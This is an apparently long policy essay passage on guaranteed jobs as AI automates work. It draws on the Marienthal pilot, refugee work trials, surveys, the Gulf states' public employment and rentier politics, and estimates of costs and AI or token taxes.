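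Most participants had moved to new firms and industries, and Ahammer and his co-authors found no sign that they had taken jobs from others. Employers may have been overlooking capable older people, who could prove their ability once hired. Proving their ability would help less in an automated economy, where a capable person could still cost more than a machine.

The scheme had no measurable effect on health in the short run, which agrees with the Marienthal results. The New Deal's Civilian Conservation Corps did seem to lengthen its members' lives, but it also fed and housed them.

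### The same money, with and without work

People in Marienthal may have felt better because they had more money, not because they were working. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the extra €390 a month explains the gains, but their study had no comparison group that received the money without a job.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs and many have little to do. The researchers randomly gave some refugees paid survey work, gave others the same weekly amount without requiring work, and kept a third group as a comparison. Work improved psychosocial wellbeing substantially more than cash did. When the researchers offered the workers the chance to continue for a while without pay, 66% were willing.

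In a 2021 draft, Hussam and colleagues reported that the cash had not improved wellbeing, even though each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings. The benefits of work went mainly to men. The study is the strongest evidence that work can be good for people apart from the pay. But it comes from a place where people can buy very few ways to fill their days, and people elsewhere have more choice.

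Cash had a very different result in a German trial that paid people €1,200 a month for three years with no conditions. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, reports large improvements in mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, many of which lasted after the payments stopped. Kasy helped run the trial. He and Lehner attribute the improvements to greater autonomy, and think the payments were large and predictable enough for people to change their lives. Several American and Canadian trials found weaker effects on mental health or none.

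The German recipients hardly changed how much they worked, so the trial mostly shows how the money affected people who kept working as before. It doesn't show how they would have felt if the money had replaced their jobs. Kasy and Lehner conclude that a basic income would suit most people, while guaranteed jobs would do more for the long-term unemployed.

### What people would take to give up work

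Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. He asked those in work whether they would quit their jobs for a guaranteed income worth 60% of their salary, then 70%, and so on up to 120%.

A slight majority would have left for 80% of their salary, and about 75% for the full amount, but 20% would have stayed even if offered 120%. The share who would have stayed at 120% was highest in India (29%), where the online sample was mostly urban graduates, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

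Jacobs's model makes these answers easier to interpret. In simplified form, the payment that would just persuade someone to leave is

*T* = *M* + *N*

where *M* is the pay they would give up and *N* is the value, in money, of everything else the job offers compared with life outside it. If someone earning €2,000 a month would leave for €1,600, *N* is −€400. They may enjoy their work and find it meaningful, but they would rather have the time. This seems to be true of many people in the survey, even though 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs and only about a quarter of those Jacobs could classify worked mainly for pay and benefits.

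Many people said they would keep working in some form if they left their jobs. Among those who valued their jobs mainly for status, 55% said they would start a business, look for another job or do similar work. Among those who cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 57% said they would volunteer or care for others. Most people seem to believe they could find dignity without their current employer.

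These were answers to a hypothetical question, and choosing to leave is different from being replaced, partly because people who choose to leave can tell themselves that their employer wanted them to stay. Still, the survey suggests that a job guarantee would matter most to a minority who need a workplace to feel useful, which is a reason to make guaranteed jobs voluntary.

### Elster's objection

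In his 1988 essay *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?*, the philosopher Jon Elster argued that a government cannot give people self-respect by creating jobs for that purpose. He accepted that people get self-respect from working, but thought it was a by-product of producing something others want and couldn't be gained by aiming at it directly. A job created to give the worker self-respect exists for the worker's sake, not for the people who receive the product, and a worker who realises this has little reason to feel proud of it.

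Elster's objection applies to jobs whose main purpose is to occupy the person doing them. Public funding alone doesn't make a job pointless in this sense. Few people regard a teacher's salary as charity, because parents want their children taught.

Most Marienthal jobs were not like that, so the programme is an incomplete test. Its official aim was to end long-term unemployment, but its staff looked for work that somebody wanted done. The social enterprise took orders and earned revenue, and anyone could pick vegetables from a garden that participants had planted. The sociologists Quinz and Flecker separately interviewed participants and concluded that the benefits depended on the work being purposeful and suited to each person, a conclusion Elster could accept.

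The survey is also a poor measure of the kind of esteem Elster had in mind. The recognition score came from two statements, about being important to one's friends and about whether friends valued one's company. People might have answered more positively because they were more cheerful or could afford to go out. The questions about shared purpose were much closer to Elster's concern, since they covered whether people felt they made a meaningful contribution to society and were a valuable part of it. The early group scored only 0.06 higher on these questions, and the true effect could be zero. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that guaranteed work made people feel needed, though it was too small to rule it out.

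Even if Elster is right, a job could still provide some of the benefits on Jahoda's list, since pointless work can fill the day and let people meet colleagues. Hussam and colleagues created jobs in the refugee camps to study how work affects people, and those jobs improved wellbeing. But the refugees may well have thought that someone needed their survey answers, so we don't know whether work they knew to be useless would have helped as much.

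### If a machine could do it better

None of these researchers told workers that a machine could do their job better. If an AI system could catalogue the museum's collection in an afternoon, Werner V. would still have colleagues and somewhere to go each morning, but he would know that the museum was waiting months for something it could have had the same day. The museum would be doing him a favour by employing him, which is the situation Elster described.

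Other guaranteed jobs would hold up better because people care who does them. An elderly resident who wants company may value a visit because a person has chosen to come. A family may prefer an urn that someone painted by hand, even if a machine could paint it more neatly. A guarantee that aimed to preserve dignity would therefore need to concentrate on this kind of work. It is uncertain whether there would be enough of it for everyone, and whether people would still prefer a human once machines became good company.

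In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a lower income to leave their jobs, by about two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This effect was stronger among those who valued purpose or community than among those who worked mainly for pay. People who felt threatened may have expected to lose their jobs anyway, which would make a guaranteed payment more attractive, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference. Perhaps work feels less meaningful to people who think a machine could soon do it. Jacobs points out, though, that his data can't establish cause and effect. Pessimistic people might both fear AI and ask for less.

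Social expectations could change too. In 2014 the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they spent their days much as before. They no longer felt they were failing to do what society expected of them. If machines did most work and nobody expected adults to have jobs, unemployment might hurt less, and a guaranteed job would then do less for people's dignity.

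The original Marienthal study is a reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. Most of the town was out of work, so being unemployed was normal there, and people still became resigned. But they were also poor and had grown up expecting to work in the factory. The Gulf monarchies, where many citizens hold secure state jobs with little to do, offer a closer comparison.

### Dignity and power

The Marienthal survey had no questions about voting, joining a union, attending meetings or contacting officials, even though researchers in the 1930s had found people in the same town withdrawing from civic life. The closest were two of its ten questions about risk, which covered how risky people thought it was to disagree with an authority figure or to voice an unpopular opinion in a meeting at work. The other eight covered topics such as gambling and heavy drinking. The combined answers to all ten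 questions hardly differed between the two groups.

The other studies don't fill the gap. Hussam and colleagues measured work rights and power within the household, but more say at home would not give a refugee any influence over the government that bars her from working. Ahammer and colleagues looked mainly at employment and health.

Jacobs did ask about politics, and found that workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than pay became more pessimistic about politics the more they expected AI to damage work in their industry. Those in Britain were also more likely to call the system rigged. Losing dignity may therefore make people angry, which can lead them to organise or to vote for a party that does nothing for them. His survey measured opinions and voting intentions, not whether people had any influence.

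INET Oxford argues that a guaranteed job improves vulnerable people's bargaining position with employers, officials and partners. This is plausible because, as economists argue, people with an alternative can hold out for better terms, but the pilot did not test it. Collective agreements set minimum wages in Austria, so a programme for 112 people in one town was unlikely to change those minimums.

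Guaranteed work could plausibly raise or lower political participation. People who get out of the house, meet colleagues and feel more secure may find it easier to organise. But they may also have less to complain about, or more to lose by complaining. A government could give its citizens pleasant, respected jobs and still ignore them, whereas Argentina's picketers could win concessions while unemployed.

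The right to refuse a job is a source of both dignity and power. A Hungarian mayor could threaten to take away a villager's only income, whereas someone in Marienthal could decline a guaranteed job and keep their benefits. This probably made the jobs feel less like an order, although nobody compared them with compulsory versions of the same work. But Austrian law normally lets the employment service stop the benefits of people who refuse suitable work, and participants could refuse only because the service relaxed this rule for the pilot. The service also set the programme's end date in advance, and the programme ended in March 2024.

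## The Gulf monarchies: secure state jobs for citizens whose labour was not needed

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain. For about half a century, their governments have had large incomes that hardly depended on their citizens' work. Oil and gas employed less than 3% of the region's workers, according to the IMF's *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* (2012). The rulers used much of the money to give citizens secure state jobs, and let companies hire migrants for most other work. This makes the Gulf the closest existing parallel to a job guarantee in an automated economy.

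### Who works for the state

In Kuwait, the UAE and Qatar, more than four in five working citizens had government jobs in 2017–18. In the other three Gulf monarchies, fewer than half did.

| | Working citizens with government jobs, 2017–18 | Migrants' share of private jobs, 2024 | Citizens' share of all workers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 84.2% | 95.8% | 15.3% |
| UAE | 83.2% | no data | no data |
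| Qatar | 81.1% | 99.4% | 5.2% |
| Oman | 45.0% | 78.0% | 23.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 44.7% | 79.7% | 24.4% |
| Bahrain | 34.0% | 81.9% (2023) | 22.2% |

The government shares come from *GCC*, by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets and migration. They may leave out soldiers and police, so the true shares are probably higher. The rest of the table uses GLMM data on the whole workforce and later GLMM data on private jobs. Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million* gives a much higher official government share of 83.5% for the whole region, with 14.2% in private jobs. But that would mean only about 800,000 citizens had private jobs, when Saudi Arabia alone had 2.4 million in 2024.

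Migrants affected citizens' private job prospects much as a cheap machine would. Gulf firms could hire migrants, whose labour *Arab Gulf States* (Hertog, 2014) calls "cheap and easily controlled", so they had little reason to outbid the government for citizens. In 2024, Saudi citizens earned an average of 10,159 riyals a month and foreign workers 4,376, according to the financial news site Argaam. The two groups often do different jobs, so the gap for the same work is smaller. Still, the gap helps explain why a better alternative to private work did not push up private wages in the Gulf as it did in rural India, where landowners had nobody else to hire.

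State jobs also paid more than private ones, on average 18.3% more in the UAE and 33.6% more in Qatar, according to Argaam figures that do not adjust for education or occupation. Kuwait's public wage bill rose from 12.8% of GDP in 2019–20 to 15.4% in 2024–25. That bill overstates the cost of employing citizens whose labour was not needed, because it includes teachers, doctors and foreign staff whom any government would need. But it is far larger than the bill for Hungary's public works, which cost a little over 0.7% of GDP at their busiest.

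Kuwait's government kept hiring citizens after the oil price collapsed in 2014. GLMM's *Kuwait* lists 274,383 citizens in government jobs at the end of 2015 and 375,847 at the end of 2024. The number in private jobs rose by only about 3,500 over the same period, so government jobs accounted for 97% of the increase in Kuwaitis' employment. In Saudi Arabia, the number of citizens in private jobs rose by about 40%, though the government changed its counting methods during those years.

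### How firm the promise was

Kuwait came closest to making a state job a legal right. Its constitution gives citizens a right to work and directs the state to make work available. According to The Times Kuwait's *Public wage bill in Kuwait is the highest among GCC countries*, the World Bank called public employment there almost guaranteed. An article for the Economic Research Forum describes a "public employment guarantee scheme". But unlike India's 2005 act, the constitution sets no deadline for a job offer and provides no allowance for people still waiting.

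Elsewhere in the Gulf, a state job was mostly an expectation rather than a legal right. Saudi and Emirati basic law commits the state to helping citizens find work, which is a weaker promise than hiring them. *Structural unemployment*, published by Germany's civic education agency (bpb), describes jobs for life as the main part of an unwritten contract between Gulf ruling families and their citizens.

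Oman could not afford to guarantee state jobs as its richer neighbours did. The World Bank's *Tackling the public sector wage bill in the GCC* describes how the government limited recruitment and retired everyone with more than 30 years of service. The retirees received generous pensions, worth 77% of their final pay, so young Omanis who had expected to be hired lost more than they did. Kuwait, by contrast, had recruited almost a third of its civil servants in the previous five years.

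### Rentier state theory

A rentier state is one funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 from the case of Iran, and others soon applied it to the Gulf. In its usual form, the theory has five steps.

1. The government sells oil abroad and collects the income directly, using very few workers.
2. It therefore doesn't need to tax its citizens, and loses a reason to bargain with them or care how productive they are.
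3. It spends some of the money on jobs, subsidies and free services, which keeps people reasonably content.
4. In return, citizens accept little say in how the country is run.
5. Families and companies come to depend on the state for their income, so few people can afford to finance or join an opposition. The same oil money pays for the police.

People who worry about gradual disempowerment expect automation to put many other governments in this position.

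The fourth step is the least convincing, because nobody ever negotiated the deal. Some citizens may well have thought it fair, while others may have stayed quiet because protest was dangerous, and outside observers cannot tell the two apart. Kuwaitis also insisted on an elected parliament during the decades when they received the jobs and subsidies, which would not be expected if they had accepted the benefits in exchange for staying quiet.

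### Does oil weaken democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, even allowing for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such studies could not separate the effect of oil from everything else that distinguishes one country from another. Their objection is easier to see in a simplified equation:

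*D* = *a* + *y* + *bR*

Here *D* is a country's democracy score in a given year, *R* is its oil income, and *b* is the effect of oil. The term *a* covers permanent features of the country, such as its geography or how it was founded, and *y* covers anything that affects every country in that year. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938, and Sweden already had an elected parliament. If a study compares the two countries and leaves out *a*, its estimate of *b* will include a difference that existed before the oil was found.

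Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that a country became less democratic as it came to depend more on oil and minerals.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and models. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil for most of the earlier period, until governments in developing countries took control of it in the 1970s. Estimating a single *b* for two centuries averages a long period with no effect and a short one with a large effect, which can hide the recent change.

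Following countries over time also has a weakness in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia has always had a very low democracy score, so there is no decline for oil to explain. If oil mattered there, it prevented an improvement that would otherwise have happened. Researchers can only estimate that improvement from countries without oil, and their estimate depends on which countries they choose. Haber and Menaldo did set out their comparisons explicitly, unlike many earlier studies.

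Andersen and Ross seem to have the better argument about the modern period, because their explanation fits both sets of results. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) makes the fairly narrow claim that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last. Andersen and Ross argue that the harm began once governments collected the petroleum income themselves. This is a problem for supporters of a job guarantee, because a government would have to collect a great deal of income from AI companies to pay for one.

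### What Kuwait's parliament could do

Kuwait is the best test of whether citizens can have power over a state that needs neither their work nor their taxes. Twenty elected members wrote Kuwait's constitution over six months, while eleven appointed members attended without voting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The emir chose the prime minister, but elected members of parliament could block laws, question ministers and remove them. Saudi Arabia's king appoints his consultative council, and the UAE's federal council can only advise.

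Members of parliament used these powers to win benefits for voters. State employees received a 25% pay rise in 2012. Oxford Business Group's *Reforms to welfare spending and subsidies to prepare public finances* describes a popular bill to raise child and housing allowances, which legislators were advancing against the government's wishes. In 2016 parliament let the government raise electricity prices for businesses and for foreign residents, who could not vote, but exempted citizens' homes.

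The UAE, however, employed almost the same share of its citizens as Kuwait without a comparable parliament. Elections therefore can't explain why the jobs existed. Elections mattered more when a government wanted to take something away from its citizens. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a value-added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020. Kuwait's parliament never approved one, and in 2020 the IMF was still urging the government to "redouble efforts to engage parliament" on its budget reforms.

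Parliament was also part of the patronage system. According to the Economic Research Forum, the government and most legislators wanted to keep the economy in public hands so they could control who benefited from oil money. Members who helped constituents get jobs could expect votes in return, as Argentina's party brokers did.

Kuwait's oil workers had bargaining power that most state employees lacked, because the state would quickly lose money if they stopped working. In 2016 the government proposed a new public pay scale, partly because oil workers earned so much more than other employees. The oil workers went on strike, and RANE's *Kuwait Stumbles Amid Critical Reform* (2016) reports that the government agreed to exempt 20,000 of them. Existing union members would get raises of 7.5% a year, enough to double their pay in about ten years, and new workers would get 5%. Clerks in an overstaffed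 ministry were on the same public payroll but could not have won such terms by striking.

### The payouts of 2011 and the cuts after 2014

Gulf rulers spent heavily when uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced roughly $130 billion in new spending, and Oman's sultan promised 50,000 jobs after protests in the port of Sohar. Few of the people who benefited had gone on strike. Their governments spent the money to reduce the risk of revolt after presidents fell in Tunisia and Egypt.

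The Saudi package included 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs much of the country's internal security, so the spending could both please job-seekers and make future protests easier to suppress. In Bahrain, payments to families did not prevent mass demonstrations, which the government crushed with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Many Shia Bahrainis had complained that the state excluded them from government jobs, particularly in the army and police.

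The money became scarcer when the oil price fell in 2014. *Social spending, expenditure efficiency and fiscal sustainability* (2025), by the UN's economic commission for the region (ESCWA), reports that Kuwait's budget went from a surplus of 31% of GDP in 2011 to a deficit of 31.6% in 2020. The pandemic also reduced demand for oil that year.

Governments across the region raised fuel, water or electricity prices. When people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and became more repressive, according to research summarised by Chan and colleagues. In September 2017 the Saudi authorities arrested clerics, writers and Essam al-Zamil, an economist who had questioned the planned sale of shares in the state oil company. The new crown prince was also removing rivals and critics at the time, so the price rises were not the only cause of the arrests.

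Public anger could still affect policy. Saudi Arabia cut state employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them the following April, after online calls for protests. Officials cited the budget, which had indeed improved. Hertog wrote in The Jordan Times that mass layoffs by Gulf governments were "politically unrealistic". Citizens who already had state jobs could evidently make it risky for governments to dismiss them, even where they could not vote.

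### Kuwait loses its parliament

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Meshal, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His decree gave parliament's powers to himself and the government, according to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024). ABC News' *Kuwait's emir dissolves parliament again, amid political gridlock in oil-rich nation* reported that he blamed political deadlock and corruption. Kuwait was indeed deadlocked and had just held its fourth election in as many years, according to DW's *Kuwait* (2024), so some Kuwaitis may have been glad of a break. But an earlier emir had also suspended parliament in 1976, when he faced opposition.

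Almost everyone with a state job kept it when Kuwait lost its parliament. About 377,000 Kuwaitis worked for the government in mid-2024, soon after the dissolution, and about as many did in early 2025. State employees made up more than four fifths of the citizen workforce, but this did not enable them to protect the parliament through which they had won much of their pay.

Courts have since sentenced former members of parliament to prison for criticising the state. On 5 September 2026 the country's highest appeal court sentenced five of them and another social media user to between one and three years, two of the six in their absence, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). The charges included challenging the emir's powers and spreading false news. The court also convicted 15 other people without punishing them, which gives them good reason to keep quiet. Three days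 later, another court upheld an eight-year sentence for a former member.

Kuwait's government has also been taking away people's citizenship, on which their access to state jobs and benefits depends. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* counts 71,059 people by April 2026, or 4.6% of citizens. A Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could be 250,000 to 300,000 including wives, children and grandchildren who had gained citizenship through them. The government says these people obtained their nationality improperly. The interior minister also wanted to stop abuse of citizenship benefits, according to Semafor's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026).

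Some of the claims to citizenship may well have been fraudulent, but critics of the government have lost their citizenship too. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* quotes a July 2026 post by one of them, the academic Mohammed Al-Matar, who wrote that others stripped of citizenship had lost their jobs and property. In August the government approved changes that would end naturalised citizens' political rights and widen the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026).

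A Hungarian mayor could threaten a villager with the loss of a job, but a Kuwaiti could lose a job, a home and legal status together, so even a small chance of that may be enough to silence someone. A legal right to work would not help much, because it belongs only to citizens and the government decides who is a citizen.

### Content and dependent

In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues cite survey research showing that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. The researchers attribute this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. This is only indirect evidence about Gulf citizens, because the research covers Arab countries generally, many of which are much poorer than the Gulf monarchies. It also doesn't show whether public employees would have been just as happy with the same money and no job, because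 it compares them with private employees.

The finding weakens Elster's objection to jobs created for the worker's sake, since some Gulf state jobs come close to this. People can apparently be content in such jobs, although being satisfied with life is not the same as feeling needed.

Many young citizens would rather wait for a state job than take private work. Chan and colleagues treat this as a sign of how attractive state jobs are, but also as part of a wider dependence. The lowest wage these citizens will accept is so high that they find it hard to move into private jobs when the state can no longer afford to hire them. Chan and colleagues present the Gulf as evidence that state employment is compatible with high wellbeing, but warn that it can also erode people's control over their lives.

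Cash payments would reduce this dependence. Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, proposes an unconditional payment to every adult citizen in place of some state jobs and energy subsidies, which he says favour richer households. He thinks officials would find a universal payment harder to tamper with because they could not choose who received it. But the emir could still cancel it, and anyone stripped of citizenship would presumably lose it.

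### A mistaken claim about poverty

Some writers on AI use the Gulf to argue that states stop looking after people they don't need. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and assert that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. The average Saudi worker earns 10,159 riyals (about $2,700) a month, and nearly half of working citizens in both countries had government jobs in 2017–18. Averages hide the Saudis and Omanis who are poor, but they are a minority.

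Kuwait fits the claim even less. *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state* describes the country's economy as relatively egalitarian, with oil money paying for citizens' health care, education and social security.

Gulf rulers did not need most citizens' labour, yet they made those citizens fairly rich. They may have done so from fear of revolt, family and tribal ties, religious duty or a wish to be admired, and they could afford the share of oil money it took. But most citizens had no reliable way to make their rulers do anything. Their position resembles the comfortable form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

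### Where the parallel fails

Few countries could afford what Kuwait does. If it sold 2.5 million barrels of oil a day at $70 each, it would take in about $41,000 a year for each of its 1.5 million citizens, before costs. To have as much per person, the US government would need about $14 trillion a year, nearly half the country's GDP. Automation might eventually produce that much taxable income, but a government with less to spend would have to offer fewer jobs or lower pay, as Oman did.

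The ruling families also held power before the oil money arrived, those of Kuwait and Oman since the eighteenth century. Oil may have helped these monarchies survive, but they did not replace democracies. A country that already had strong courts, free elections and independent unions when it automated would start from a much better position, though Kuwait's experience is a warning to countries whose institutions are only partly democratic.

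The most important difference between the Gulf and an economy run by machines is that the Gulf still needed human labour. Its governments could do without most of their citizens' work because millions of migrants built towers, drove taxis and cared for children.

The position of migrants also counts against the theory that people have power because others depend on their work. Gulf economies would have stopped without migrants, yet they could not vote, rarely got state jobs and risked deportation if they caused trouble. Employers could replace one migrant with another from abroad, so each had little to bargain with, and the law gave migrants few ways to act together. Citizens did much less of the necessary work but had far more influence, because they had legal status, family connections and, in Kuwait, a vote in parliamentary elections until the emir decided that he could rule without a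 parliament.

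## Paying for a guarantee, and protecting it, when most labour is unnecessary

Kuwait could put most of its working citizens on the public payroll because oil brought in so much money per person. A government elsewhere that wanted to employ most of its people would have to get the money from whoever owned the machines, and keep paying its employees after they had lost much of their power to insist on it.

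### What a universal scheme would cost

The cost of a job guarantee as a share of GDP is

*C* = *N* × *w* × (1 + *b* + *k*) ÷ *Y*

where *N* is the number of people in the programme, *w* is a year's pay, *b* and *k* are benefits and other costs as shares of pay, and *Y* is GDP. A Levy Economics Institute (2018) policy note put benefits at 25% of pay and other costs at 20%. At the $25 an hour in Pressley's resolution, a job of 2,000 hours a year pays $50,000 and costs the government $72,500.

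The table applies this to an American economy of about $32 trillion. Fifteen million is roughly the number of Americans who were unemployed at the worst point of the 2009 recession. One hundred million is nearly 60% of today's labour force. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, estimates that AI and automation could replace close to that many jobs in ten years. The figure came from asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions, so it is more of an illustration than a forecast.

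| | Cost a year | Share of GDP now | Output doubles, pay stays at $25 | Output and pay both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million jobs | $1.09 trillion | 3.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 million jobs | $7.25 trillion | 22.7% | 11.3% | 22.7% |

These are gross costs. The government would save on other benefits and get some of the pay back in tax, but it would lose the tax that people used to pay on private wages. American governments at all levels collect taxes worth about 25% of GDP (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*), so the larger programme would need almost as much money again.

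Doubling output halves the burden only if the guaranteed wage stays the same. Participants could then buy as much as before, but their pay would halve relative to average income. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same trade-off in the existing US budget. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rose in proportion, federal debt in 30 years would be lower than projected by 39% of GDP. About three quarters of that improvement would come from letting benefits and other spending fall behind national income. Money that a government saves this way is not available to give the people who rely on its promises a share of the growth.

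### Published American estimates

Most published estimates are lower than these because they assume lower pay or fewer people. The Levy plan offered 15 million jobs at $15 an hour, which comes to about $650 billion a year if everyone works full time, or 3.2% of GDP in 2018. *The Federal Job Guarantee*, published that year by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, set out a plan by the economists Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton. Common Dreams (2019) describes it as 10.7 million jobs paying at least $11.83 an hour with health benefits. The economists put the cost at roughly $543 billion a year, or about $51,000 a job, according to the Progressive Policy Institute (2018), which opposed the idea.

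As an example of what the country could afford, Sperling gives 20 million jobs in care, teaching and counselling at $75,000 each, a total of $1.5 trillion. In May 2026 Tcherneva presented a much smaller figure of $314 billion to $627 billion a year, or 0.8% to 1.5% of GDP, with a peak of 1.93%. She calls this the budget impact in her slides, so it probably subtracts savings and extra tax revenue. At $72,500 a job, $627 billion would pay for fewer than nine million jobs.

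The number of people who would sign up is the weakest part of all these cost estimates. The Hamilton Project (2019) found that US proposals ranged from several thousand participants to more than 10 million, depending on who was eligible. Even a plan open to everyone is hard to cost, because people who already have jobs might switch. According to Tcherneva, 35% of working Americans are hourly employees who earn less than $25 an hour. That is roughly 57 million people, and if they all moved to public jobs paying $25 an hour, the programme would cost about 13% of GDP. Many employers would raise pay to keep them, so the cost would be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

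Running the programme could be as hard as paying for it. Common Dreams quotes the economist Dean Baker, a sympathetic doubter, who notes that the federal government employs only 2.2 million people outside the postal service. But the WPA, after only three years, employed about 6% of the American labour force at its peak, equivalent to around 10 million people today.

### From taxing wages to taxing machines

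About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, point out. If wages shrink as a share of the economy, that revenue shrinks with them. Their technical paper gives the most a government could raise from taxing labour, as a share of output:

(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much less people work when tax takes more of their pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the ceiling is 50% of output when capital's share is one third, roughly as it is now. The ceiling falls to 29% when that share is two thirds and to 9.5% when it is nine tenths. Raising that 9.5% would require a 95% tax on everyone's pay, and it would still not cover the 100 million jobs in an economy twice today's size. A tax of about 13% on capital income would cover them, but the government would have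 to collect it from owners who could resist or move abroad.

European budgets could come under strain much sooner. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled a wave of automation that raises output in the European Union by 12% without putting anyone out of work. Budget deficits still grew by nearly 1% of value added. Income moved from labour to capital, which European governments tax more lightly, and people wanted more public services as they got richer. Services could grow by 7.3% before the deficit rose, but people wanted them to grow by 11.3%. If foreigners owned the new machines, the deficit rose even when services did not grow. That result matters for countries that will use AI systems but own few of the companies that make them.

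Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation from wages to consumption, because people keep buying things whoever earns the income. Consumption is about two thirds of the American economy, so covering 100 million jobs would take a 34% tax on everything people buy, on top of existing taxes. The rate would be 17% if output doubled and the wage stayed the same. If AI systems eventually ran companies and reinvested most of the proceeds in more data centres, there would be little consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model.

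A token tax could fit either approach. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman behind the House bill to tax AI for jobs, wants to charge AI providers more when big corporations use their systems, and sees slower adoption as an advantage. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he proposed adjusting the rate until the programme created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez would instead tax final consumers' use but not businesses'. Korinek and Lockwood agree, because taxing the AI that firms use in production discourages investment.

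The bill's starting rates are too low to do what Casar hopes. A 3% tax on AI revenue would pay for 15 million jobs only if AI sales reached $36 trillion, more than the whole American economy. The rate would rise with unemployment, but it would have to rise far above 3%. A 3% tax would also save few jobs. In the earlier example, a firm replaced a worker who could earn $16 in a public job with a machine costing $12. The tax would raise the machine's cost to $12.36, and the firm would keep the worker only if the tax was above 33%.

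Rates that high would slow the economy. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), output eventually fell to about 78% of its untaxed level when the model let AI companies respond to a levy by supplying less. Revenue was 5% to 25% lower than without that response. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) supports taxing AI once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, a condition its authors think could soon hold. Exempting businesses, as Irwin and his co-authors suggest, would avoid much of the damage to output but leave firms' reasons to automate unchanged.

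Collecting the tax also poses problems. Under the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, the cloud company that runs an AI model would check how many tokens the developer had sold. If it could not verify the count, it would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, which would help countries without AI companies of their own. But a firm that ran a freely available model on its own computers would have no cloud company to report it, and the United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, but to start charging it only when AI profits become very large. That order makes sense, since voters would then have to defend an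 existing law rather than win a new one.

### A government that issues its own money

Some of the job guarantee's best-known supporters deny that the state has to collect the money first. Tcherneva and L. Randall Wray, who led the Levy study, subscribe to modern monetary theory, which holds that a government that issues its own currency can always pay its bills in that currency. On this view, taxes matter because they reduce private spending, which makes room for public spending without inflation, and a country can afford a guarantee as long as it has the people, materials and energy the programme needs. The Levy study estimated that 15 million jobs would raise inflation by at most 0.74 percentage points.

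Critics accept that such a government can always print money but doubt that it would stop in time. Once prices began to rise, it would have to raise taxes or cut spending when doing so was unpopular. Savers might also move their money abroad, which would weaken the currency and make imports more expensive. The economist Guy Standing, who has long supported a basic income, argues in openDemocracy's *Why a Job Guarantee is a bad joke for the precariat* that little would hold wages down if nobody feared unemployment. Some governments also cannot print money freely. Austria uses the euro, which it cannot issue at will, and in the 1990s Argentina promised to exchange its pesos for dollars, which limited how many pesos it could issue.

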